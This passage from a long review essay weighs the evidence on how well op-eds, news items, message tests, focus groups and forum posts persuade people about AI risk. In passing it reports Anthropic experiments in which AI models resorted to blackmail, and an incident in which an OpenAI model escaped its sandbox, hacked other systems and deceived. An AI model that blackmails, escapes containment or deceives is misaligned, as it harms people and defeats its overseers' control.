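| Large newspaper, effect of the climate op-ed | 400,000 | 11% | 50% | 22,000 | $0.45 |
| Small magazine, effect of the climate op-ed | 50,000 | 11% | 50% | 2,750 | $3.64 |
| Small magazine, readers who mostly skim | 50,000 | 3% | 50% | 750 | $13.33 |

The second row may be a better guide than the first, because Lindzen was writing about how dangerous something is, which is closer to AI risk than railway funding is. His op-ed also had the smallest effect of the five op-eds on the combined score. The 3% in the last row is only a guess at what happens outside an experiment. The cost per changed mind ranges widely, from 25 cents to $13, but even $13 looks cheap if changing a mind is worth much to the campaigner. Most AI researchers who write op-eds do so without paying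 a firm, so they mainly give up time.

These effects would not show up in a national poll. Coppock and colleagues estimate that even a very successful op-ed reaches about 0.2% of American adults. If it changed the minds of 10% of those readers, national opinion would move by 0.02 percentage points. A campaign that judged its op-eds by national polls would conclude that they had failed, even if each one worked as well as those in the experiment.

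### From assigned reading to real publication

Coppock and colleagues accept that their results may be an upper bound. Their participants on Mechanical Turk spent between two and four minutes on an op-ed, about twice as long as Otto assumed for newspaper readers when he estimated the cost of attention. Outside an experiment, people also skip articles that look boring or disagreeable, so those articles don't persuade them.

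Nobody has measured whether people who choose to read AI articles are easier or harder to persuade than the average participant, which is the problem that Leeper's equation describes. Those who would open an article about AI catastrophe may already be worried, which leaves less room to persuade them. Or they may be curious and have no firm opinion, in which case the experiment understates the effect on them.

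The participants also saw only one side of the argument, while journalists often quote a critic and editors sometimes print an opposing piece. A survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, suggests that including counterarguments could matter a lot. In the first round of the survey, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, each short argument for AI risk came with counterarguments. Afterwards, 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 did not change it, although many who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall, but only slightly. In the largest round, 20% of answers went up, 15% went down and 65% did not change.

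The first round was very small, and the arguments were much shorter than an op-ed. Even so, a balanced news report that gives a critic the last few paragraphs could plausibly leave its readers less worried than before.

Field experiments avoid most of these problems, and they find much smaller effects. Coppock and colleagues describe two. Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009) sent randomly chosen households in Virginia either the left-leaning Washington Post or the right-leaning Washington Times, and sent others neither. They found little evidence that the newspapers changed political knowledge, opinions about events or turnout. Both newspapers did increase support for the Democratic candidate for governor, even though the Times leaned right. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) ran a laboratory and a field experiment side by side. Some attitudes shifted considerably in the laboratory, but in the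 field only one of 17 outcomes changed significantly, about as many as chance alone would produce.

Many people in these studies may never have read the newspapers they received. Coppock and colleagues argue that the experiments were therefore too weak to detect modest effects, and they may well be right. But a campaigner pays to publish an article whether or not people read it, so an estimate of its effect should include the people who don't.

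A third field experiment measured the effect of news articles on public discussion, including among people who may not have read them. In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017), King, Schneer and White recruited 48 mostly small American media outlets. Small groups of them agreed to publish articles on a chosen policy subject in weeks the researchers picked at random. The articles produced 13,166 extra Twitter posts about the broad policy area over the week, an increase of 62.7% relative to a normal day.

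The Harvard Gazette reported this as a rise in discussion of more than 62%, but that figure compares a week's extra posts with one day's usual number. Spread over seven days, the rise is about 9%, which is still a lot for about three outlets, most of them small. According to the same report, the balance of opinion in the posts also shifted by several percentage points. Some of that shift may have come from people who already agreed with the articles and now had a reason to post. An op-ed can therefore have effects that no experiment on its readers would detect. But this evidence comes from several outlets covering a subject together, and a single op-ed may have much less effect.

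### News items about AI

The best-known studies of AI risk articles come from the Existential Risk Observatory, whose awareness surveys appear in the first section. For its first study, it recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered questions before and after reading an article or watching a video. The items included a Washington Post article about the worst AI scenario, a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, and a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie.

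The study measured awareness in two ways. The first used the Observatory's usual question about three possible causes of human extinction, and counted participants who added AI to their list afterwards or moved it up. Between 26% and 64% did so, depending on the article or video, with an average of 40%. For the second, participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

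The first measure is easy to satisfy, because someone who has just read about AI causing human extinction will probably mention AI when asked about human extinction, even if the article didn't convince them. It also counts movement in only one direction. By that standard, the AI Impacts arguments would have succeeded with 20% of people, although nearly as many moved the other way. The second measure is better in this respect, because people who lowered their estimates bring the average down.

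A commenter on Otto's later survey raised another problem. People can take AI risk seriously and still think three other causes of extinction are more likely. Otto agreed but doubted that this made much difference, because few people have three other serious worries about extinction.

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with seven new items and 350 Americans, again 50 per item. This time it also asked participants to rate their concern from 0 to 10. The table gives the change after reading or watching each item.

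| Item | Added AI to the list or moved it up | Rise in average estimate of extinction from AI (percentage points) | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
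| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News article, an AI pioneer on human extinction | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |
| Fox News video, the White House on AI concerns | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |

The Observatory thought trust in the outlet might explain the differences. Among participants who had seen an item from The Economist, CNN, CNBC or Time, more than 80% expressed some trust in that outlet, compared with only 55% and 62% for the two Fox items. Across both studies, items from more trusted outlets generally raised awareness more. However, the Hawking clip from CNN raised awareness far more than trust in the outlet would predict, and the Washington Post article raised it far less.

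With 50 people per item, chance can move a figure near 50% by about 14 points either way. The gap between The Economist and Fox is slightly larger than chance would easily explain, but the gaps between the other outlets could easily be chance. The items also differed in much more than their outlet. Russell and Marcus, both professors, were arguing for a pause, while the Fox video covered the White House's response to other people's concerns. To test the effect of trust in an outlet, researchers would have to show the same article under different outlets' names.

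The sample makes the Fox result even harder to interpret. A commenter on the Observatory's results pointed out that people on Prolific tend to be liberal and well educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Such people are less likely than most Americans to trust Fox, and Fox's own audience might have responded quite differently. The Observatory noted that, on the second measure, the average estimate rose much more than the median for the Fox video, so a few people may have changed their answers a lot, perhaps because they trusted the channel.

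The follow-up also asked about policy, and those answers are more useful to campaigners than either awareness measure. In Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said that AI laboratories should pause training of systems more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months rose from 24% to 39%. Including those who answered "maybe", the share rose from 61% to 73%. Support for a government moratorium, if the laboratories did not act quickly, rose from 22% to 35%.

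These gains of 13 to 15 points are not far below the 20 points in the op-ed experiment, but they depended heavily on which article or clip people saw. Support for a pause by the laboratories reached 54% among people who watched the CNN or CNBC clips, both of which argued for a pause. For Fox, the share answering "yes" fell. Participants also rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they would be to vote in a referendum on a pause. The average rose by 1.5 points for the CNN clip and for Yudkowsky's article, but by only 0.1 for the Fox article and 0.3 for the Fox video. The simplest explanation is that arguing for a policy raises support for it more than reporting the danger alone does.

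Neither study had a comparison group or a later follow-up. For the first study, the Observatory cited earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. That agrees with the op-ed experiment, but a newly formed belief about AI might fade faster or slower than an opinion about tax. The changes are too large and too consistent to be noise, but these data can't show how much of them came from the articles and how much from answering the same questions twice within minutes.

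### AI articles with a control group

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. Each article explained how future AI could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One covered only the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from the danger to those efforts.

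The frightening article raised people's assessment of existential risk from AI the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who had read nothing. The share who rated it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The 7-point rise is not directly comparable with the 20 points in the op-ed experiment, because it counts only people who chose the most extreme answer, whereas Coppock and colleagues divided the scale at the middle.

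All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. Johanna found that readers considered the hopeful article more credible and that it made regulation seem more effective. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most. The hopeful and frightening articles both made people somewhat more likely to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about AI risk in the next six months.

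This is the clearest evidence that reading one article about AI catastrophe can increase support for regulation, because it includes a comparison group that read nothing, which the Observatory's studies lack. It is not strong evidence about tone, because it used only one article of each kind and, as Otto pointed out in the comments, the articles may have differed in other ways. Johanna also warned that she had tested too many things without firm hypotheses, and asked readers to treat the results with some caution. As in the other AI studies, her participants did not choose the article they read.

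A more recent study is less encouraging for anyone trying to warn people about loss of control. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", affects how people see AI. This made little or no difference. The researchers worried that nothing people read in a single session would change their views, which would make the result meaningless, so they gave another group a packet of alarming texts, which they called the Doomsday condition.

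The packet contained excerpts from an academic overview of catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. None of the 100 Americans who read it had a background in computing, and 97 passed a comprehension test. Hou and colleagues chose alarming texts partly because an experiment by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (*Science Communication*, 2025) had found that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI.

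Hou and colleagues reported their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the observed answers are ten times more probable if views changed than if they did not. People became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor 37). These factors measure the strength of the evidence that views changed, not how far they changed, so a small shift that nearly everyone shares can produce a very large Bayes factor.

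The result on loss of human control was inconclusive. The packet covered this subject directly, including ways an AI system might seek power, but the answers did not clearly show whether readers' views had changed. With 97 readers, the study could have missed a modest change. Participants also answered different questions about control before and after reading, which may have blurred the comparison. The result on safety testing has the same problem. The result on society is the most trustworthy of the three because that question was identical both times.

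The evidence favoured little or no change in views on whether AI would replace human workers. Hou and colleagues did not ask about laws or a pause, so the study cannot show whether the packet made anyone more willing to regulate AI. They assigned people to packets at random, but compared the Doomsday readers' answers with the same readers' earlier answers rather than with those of people who read the neutral packets. For the Doomsday group, the study therefore has the same weaknesses as the Observatory's pre-post study.

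The packet made people think worse of AI in general, but it is unclear whether it convinced them of the particular danger its writers had in mind. Someone with a lower opinion of AI might support a pause, or might just stop using chatbots.

Public awareness of AI risk has also risen since the Existential Risk Observatory tested its articles. A newer round of its awareness survey, *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, found that 34% of Americans now name AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction, up from 7% at the time of the first study. People who already list AI have less room to move it up their list, so the same articles would probably score lower on that measure today. A lower score would not mean the articles had become less persuasive, because events and other coverage would already have reached some of the readers.

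## Whether the message matters more than the channel

In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, videos raised people's estimates of extinction risk by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did. The difference may have had little to do with the format, because the items included a PewDiePie video and a Washington Post article, which shared neither a script nor a speaker.

Most comparisons between channels can't isolate the effect of the channel, because the message usually changes too. An op-ed has to make its case in a few hundred words to readers who may know nothing about AI, whereas a forum writer can assume readers know the basic arguments and spend thousands of words on one of them. If the op-ed persuades more people, the cause may be the channel, the message, the people who chose to read it, or the messenger (the person or organisation readers think is speaking). To separate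 these, researchers would have to send the same message through several channels and several messages through the same channel, and randomly assign people to each combination. Nobody seems to have done this for AI risk. Existing experiments mostly vary the message, and occasionally the messenger, within a single format.

Those experiments also don't measure how many people a message reaches, which can depend heavily on both wording and channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) gives an example of each. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and then it got 10 million views on the same channel. All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total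 in 2025 and 2026, but a single paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. These cases aren't typical, and YouTube might have started recommending Spartz's video even without the new title.

### Extinction headlines in a single style

The largest experiments on the content of AI warnings kept the style constant. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They tested the common objection that talking about extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

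Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that any difference between the groups would come from the content. They then asked participants whether AI would cause or be capable of causing various outcomes ("capability"), how likely these were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be if they happened.

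The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average answer, compared with seeing no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough for several to look significant by chance, so they adjusted for this. An asterisk marks the effects that remained significant.

| Question and scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
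| Capability to cause existential harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.31 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 10) | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people slightly more willing to say that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. The quarter-point increase is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5. On the ten-point scale, the effect was about 3% of the range and could be due to chance. The capability question is also ambiguous. After the first study, Hoes and Gilardi realised that it might mix up how likely people think a harm is with how bad it would be, so they added the other two questions.

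Only one result suggests that extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, the headlines lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The larger third study did not reproduce this drop, and in the first study the headlines increased concern about immediate harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes cautiously concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

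That is a fair reading, but a rating scale is a weak test of whether extinction distracts people from other harms, because they can give every harm a 9. Newspaper space, research money and legislators' time are limited, so attention to extinction could still crowd out other harms there without changing these survey answers.

In the third study, participants thought existential harms much less likely than immediate ones, and AI less capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. Rating human extinction as no more significant than biased decisions is odd, and perhaps many participants didn't picture it very literally. Still, given the gap in likelihood, a campaigner's main obstacle seems to be that people find extinction implausible.

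### A test that put jobs first

Trippenbach and colleagues concluded from a message test that campaigners should talk about a different topic. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, and for each one they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

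Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. The three messages about children also scored most consistently, so the exact wording seemed to matter less for them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Mental health messages did badly mainly because of one about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. People picked the other mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

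Existential risk was the lowest-performing theme. According to the paper's abstract, this was true across all demographics, but in the detailed results the theme ranked worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it forces people to choose, but it can't show whether any of them works. Every question produces one "most compelling" and one "least compelling" message, so the scores only compare the messages with each other. Some theme would rank first and another last whether all 18 messages or none of them would have led people to visit their representatives' websites. The study had no comparison group, and it didn't measure beliefs before and after people read the messages or count signatures on a petition.

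Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups give a reason to doubt the winning theme. People cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a randomised survey from March 2024 that is also discouraging. Anil Menon and a colleague, Zhang, told three groups that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a fourth group no date. People who expected it soonest were not significantly more alarmed than those given distant dates. The survey tested timing rather than the subject itself, and people may react differently now, but it shows that a more urgent message about jobs does not necessarily make people worry more.

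A theme may rank highly because people already worry about it, in which case a message on that theme has less room to change their views. Extinction ranked last, yet Hoes and Gilardi found that five headlines about it shifted answers slightly. A campaigner who needs signatures this month should probably rely more on the ranking, although a trial that counted signatures would be better. Someone who wants more people to consider extinction possible needs to know how much a message changes people's views, which the ranking doesn't measure.

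Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that three findings from psychology might explain the poor result for existential risk: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with things they can't relate to their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that these mechanisms affect how people respond to messages about AI. The first explanation doesn't fit the experiments well. If thoughts of death made people dismiss the message, the extinction headlines should not have raised perceived risk, and neither should Johanna's frightening article in the previous section. It is more plausible that people have nothing familiar to compare existential risk to.

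### Making catastrophe plausible

Some focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest what might fill that gap. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of sessions with conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to record how they feel about each part of a message as they hear it.

The first script cited warnings of catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, details emerged of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (an isolated test environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. The researchers replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident.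 Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reported a sizeable persuasive effect and wrote that people no longer saw future dangers as implausible fearmongering.

The summary includes no figures for this effect, and the incident was not the only change. The new script also included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber with a better one about AI being dehumanising. Engagious was also looking for a case for regulation, and it called the optimistic script it tested the "opposition" one. Still, if people find AI risk implausible, citing an actual incident is a sensible remedy, and a randomised experiment could easily test whether it works.

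Engagious recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the incident, then to catastrophe, and ending with particular laws. Campaigners who follow this order don't have to choose between the subjects. But in the first round, people supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who only want support for those six may not need to discuss it.

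A specific scenario can also make an out-of-control AI seem as serious as a harm to a child. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws. Among voters, 69% thought a company should be liable if its AI system went rogue and shut down a power plant, and 70% thought so if its chatbot convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide. Respondents could hold a company liable for a disaster without thinking the disaster likely. But they do not seem to dismiss the idea of a rogue AI when the scenario describes what it did.

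### The case for saying "extinction"

MIRI has heard the argument for milder messages many times, and in its 2024 strategy it gave three reasons for rejecting it. First, plenty of other organisations and people already take the diplomatic approach, including some who agree with MIRI in private. Second, audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. Third, MIRI thinks governments will agree to the worldwide halt it wants only if they understand that the alternative is everyone's death. MIRI accepts that being blunt may mean fewer invitations in the short term.

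In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI president Nate Soares argues that listeners notice embarrassment, so people who speak about extinction as if it were a shameful belief teach others to treat it as one. His evidence is mostly the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Soares acknowledges that most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. The endorsements show that some respected people will publicly endorse a blunt message, but not how they would have responded to a gentler one.

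Soares also describes a disagreement over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, a friend who had helped write it concluded that this advice was wrong, because even the mild version had been slightly too controversial. Soares thought politicians had failed to see what the bill was for, because they discussed it as an ordinary regulation that would burden a growing industry. He concedes that the episode is consistent with both views.

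ControlAI's experience in Britain is better evidence, because it proved other people's prediction wrong. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls showing a draft statement to several MPs and parliamentary staff, who told ControlAI that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the statement. The word evidently did not prevent them from supporting it, though milder wording might have attracted more support, or the same support sooner.

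The messenger seems to have mattered here too. García Martínez says the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get, and that the campaign sped up after 40 or 50, as supporters introduced colleagues and more constituents wrote in. If the message stayed the same, something else must have made it easier to win support.

Blunt language can also persuade members of the public who are interested enough to attend a talk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 89 people answered the same questions before and after an event at Harvard about Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI development continues unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs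 and none raised it. There was no comparison group, so some of the rise may reflect politeness towards the speakers. The audience was also very unusual in starting at a median of 50%, and people repelled by the book's title presumably stayed away.

The two sides are partly pursuing different laws. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety testing before release, independent audits and liability for developers, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy became environmental policy. They admit that the anger could produce only shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots. For MIRI, even the laws they hope for would fall far short of the worldwide halt it wants, and someone worried about a teenager's chatbot has no obvious reason to support a halt. So a person's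 view of the best message should depend a good deal on which laws they think would be enough. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that people who hear about extinction do not care less about present harms, which removes one reason to avoid the subject.

### Fear, hope and something to do

A message about extinction can be frightening or fairly hopeful. In Johanna's experiment, 1,200 Americans read a frightening article, a hopeful one, a mixture or nothing. To study why the articles worked, she asked participants what emotions they had felt while reading, then used statistical models to estimate how much of each article's effect was due to those emotions.

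The frightening article raised perceived risk mainly by making readers afraid, though its lower credibility weakened this effect. Support for a six-month pause in AI development was higher among people who felt more fear and lower among those who felt more hope. Women and older people were also more likely to favour a pause. People who felt either emotion more strongly were more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risk in the next six months.

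Readers of the hopeful article were slightly more supportive of a federal regulator, though the difference may be due to chance. Johanna attributes it at least partly to the article's credibility and to readers' belief that regulation would work. Hope itself does not seem to explain the difference. People who felt more fear were more supportive of the regulator.

These explanations are weaker than the comparisons between articles because she assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with readers' emotions. Someone already worried about AI may have felt more fear while reading and also been more willing to support a regulator, without the fear causing that support.

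Even so, others' experience also suggests that it matters whether people believe regulation would work. García Martínez describes a parliamentarian who interrupted her to ask what he could do, because he could go home very aware and still not know. She now mentions possible next steps earlier. In the focus groups, conservatives disliked the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular measures, while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them. A warning probably needs to include a remedy that its audience believes in, and the reasons for doubt vary by audience.

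### Scientists and journalists

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of messengers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to one of four short texts or to none. Two texts explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and two warned that AI's electricity consumption could rival that of whole countries. One text of each kind cited scientists, and the other cited a news article.

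Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. Compared with reading nothing, the positive texts raised the average by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4. The source made almost no difference: the positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it cited scientists and 20.7 when it cited the news, while the negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it cited scientists and 30.4 when it cited the news. Brodeur and colleagues measured many outcomes, and the source mattered for only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, that result could easily be chance.

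The effect on policy support depended on the policy. On a scale of the same length, the positive texts raised support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, whereas the negative ones raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4. The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, although they were only about energy. That lends some support to the idea, which Trippenbach and colleagues rely on, that worries about one harm can spread to AI as a whole. However, having lower expectations of AI is still far from believing that it will cause human extinction.

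The finding about messengers applies less well to AI risk, because the versions differed only by a few words, such as "a recent scientific study" instead of "a recent news article", and by a link to the source. Neither named a person or an outlet in the text. The news versions also linked to reports about scientific research, so readers could reasonably have thought that scientists were behind both. The result shows that a generic label hardly matters, but a familiar face or a hated newspaper gives readers much more to react to.

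The messenger can also matter more when the claim is about extinction. Nobody can look up the probability that AI will kill everyone, whereas estimates of electricity use come with figures that seem checkable. People without technical knowledge may therefore have to rely on whoever is making the claim, and the best-known people making it have reputations and interests. The chief executives' warnings failed with conservatives in the focus groups, and the Existential Risk Observatory found hints that trust in the outlet matters, but neither comparison kept the message the same.

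Toscano and Stone showed people quotations about AI without saying whose they were. Sixty percent of voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, and 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's that developing AI is a moral obligation. The Pope's popularity can't explain that gap, but his statement was also much easier to agree with. To measure how much the messenger adds, the study would also have needed to show the same quotations with names to another randomly chosen group.

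## Technical forums and the persuasion of researchers

The messages in those experiments were short, and most of their readers had no technical training. AI researchers can reasonably ask for a complete argument and answers to their objections, which don't fit in a headline or an op-ed. A post on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum can be any length, other users can object in the comments, and the writer can revise the post afterwards.

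### Arguing in public

In December 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns posted a small study on both forums, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* They had asked researchers in machine learning, the method behind most modern AI, to rate eight introductions to AI risk. Users objected that the ratings measured how much researchers liked a text, when it mattered more whether the text changed their minds. One pointed out that the most popular text contained so little about AI risk that an article on another subject might have been rated highest. Someone replied, agreeing that the texts differed in content as well as presentation and that nobody had data on what researchers thought after reading them. Readers of the forum post can see these criticisms on the same page as the study, which readers of a newspaper article can seldom do.

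Another exchange in the thread was about honesty. One user suggested starting researchers on uncontroversial ideas and letting them work out the implications themselves, and mentioned propaganda in passing. Someone else found this alarming and called the technique "symmetric", a LessWrong term for methods that work as well for false claims as for true ones. The first user defended the suggestion but agreed to delete the remark about propaganda because it gave the wrong impression.

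"Symmetric" shows why forum regulars like their shared vocabulary. A single word replaced a paragraph of explanation, and the argument could move on.

### The cost of writing for insiders

Most outsiders would not understand some important terms used in discussions of AI risk, and many AI experts are unfamiliar with at least one of them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts about "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Of these experts, 77% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it.

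Forum writers can also lose touch with people who disagree with them. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes Peter McCluskey, who took part in a 2022 forecasting tournament about threats to humanity. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten there were smart people who thought recent AI advances were hype. When he met some in the tournament, he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

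Agreement on a forum is hard to interpret. A commenter with a background in academic philosophy, where convincing arguments regularly fail to produce agreement, noticed that LessWrong users agree on some big questions. The commenter wondered whether this was because they take arguments seriously or because they have similar personalities. The forums also don't contain everything insiders think. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a report on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, says that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations.

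Forum writing also seems to have little influence on academics outside the community, though the evidence is mostly indirect. The researchers in Gates and Burns's study often said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, and complained that texts were philosophical or speculative. One forum user suspected that such complaints depend on the author's status, and that a claim readers call speculative when a stranger makes it would seem deep from someone they respect. The user proposed testing this by showing researchers the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status probably matters, but doubted that the team would have the money or the access to researchers to run the test.

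### From a forum post to a conference paper

One way around the problem is to rewrite a forum argument as an academic paper. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, did this with the argument that advanced AI could develop goals its makers never intended and seek power to achieve them. He posted a long version, *AGI safety from first principles*, to the Alignment Forum in September 2020. In August 2022 he posted *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, which restates the argument in terms machine-learning researchers use.

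That essay appeared slightly too late for Gates and Burns to include in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?*, but in the discussion under the post, Gates was especially interested in testing it because Ngo had written it for ML researchers. Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann joined Ngo as co-authors, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for its 2024 meeting. The essay went from forum to conference in less than two years, while the wider argument took between three and four. Peer review gave academics a version they could cite without citing a forum, though it did not prove the argument right.

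### Which texts researchers liked

Gates and Burns randomly recruited 28 researchers who had papers at three leading machine-learning conferences in 2021. Participants rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table lists the texts by overall rank and gives their approximate rank on each question.

| Text or talk | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
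|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More is Different for AI* (first posts) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates, talk on what researchers think about AI | 2 | 2= | 2 |
| Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with AI safety | 3= | 2= | 3 |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 3= | 2= | 4= |
| Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6= | not given | 4= |
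| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 6= | 6= | 4= |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on existential risk from power-seeking AI | 8 | 6= | 8 |

Participants preferred technical material written by and for machine-learning researchers. They wanted empirical evidence and disliked an emphasis on existential risk or fear. The three texts they ranked lowest were popular among effective altruists, and Gates and Burns thought they were great, so the people trying to persuade researchers would probably have chosen the wrong texts.

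It is less clear that the preferred texts would persuade anyone. One forum user, who had spent ten minutes skipping through the video of Gates's talk, guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before, whereas someone who watched the talk would at least learn that alignment is a real research field. The talk may also have had an advantage because participants had been emailing Gates, who had not yet paid them, though Gates replied that they had seemed quite happy to criticise.

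The study had 28 participants, so the order of the middle texts could easily be due to chance. It also took place within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and AI researchers have heard much more about AI risk since. It is still a useful warning against choosing texts because insiders enjoy them. But small studies can gain authority as others repeat their findings. Field, for example, mentions the preference for technical material straight after describing Gates's interviews with around 100 AI experts, and does not say that it came from a separate study of 28 people.

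### A randomised test

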